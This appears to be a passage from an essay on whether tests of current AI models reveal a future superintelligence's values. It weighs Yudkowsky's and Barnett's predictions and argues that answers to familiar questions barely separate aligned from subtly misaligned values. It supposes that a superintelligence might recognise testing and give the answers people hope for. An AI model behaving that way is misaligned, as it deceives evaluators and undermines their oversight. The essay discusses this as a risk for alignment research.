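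Yudkowsky's prediction would gain support if models trained hard on some unrelated goal, such as making money or winning games, gradually stopped giving weight to anyone's welfare. Barnett's would gain support if models kept giving weight to welfare throughout that training and still favoured worlds full of conscious beings with good lives when the choices were unlike anything people had written about.

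Existing studies mostly test preferences about familiar things, such as kayaks, taxes and lives saved. On such questions, a machine with our values and a machine whose values are subtly wrong would give almost the same answers. Suppose the first gives the typical human answer 95% of the time and the second 94%, and we start out thinking the two are equally likely. If a machine gives the human answer to 95 of 100 independent questions, the probability that it has our values rises only from 50% to about 52%. To learn more, we would need questions on which the two machines would disagree, and for a superintelligence those may be questions about arrangements nobody has yet imagined.

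A superintelligence may also acquire its goals differently from today's systems, because its developers might rely less on human text and more on rewards for completing long tasks. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman without studying any human games. A superintelligence could then reflect on its goals and redesign itself, a process that no test of a current model reproduces. It might also recognise when people were testing it and give the answers they hoped for. Even an honest answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of what the same system would do if it could rebuild a galaxy, because choosing between two sentences has almost no consequences.
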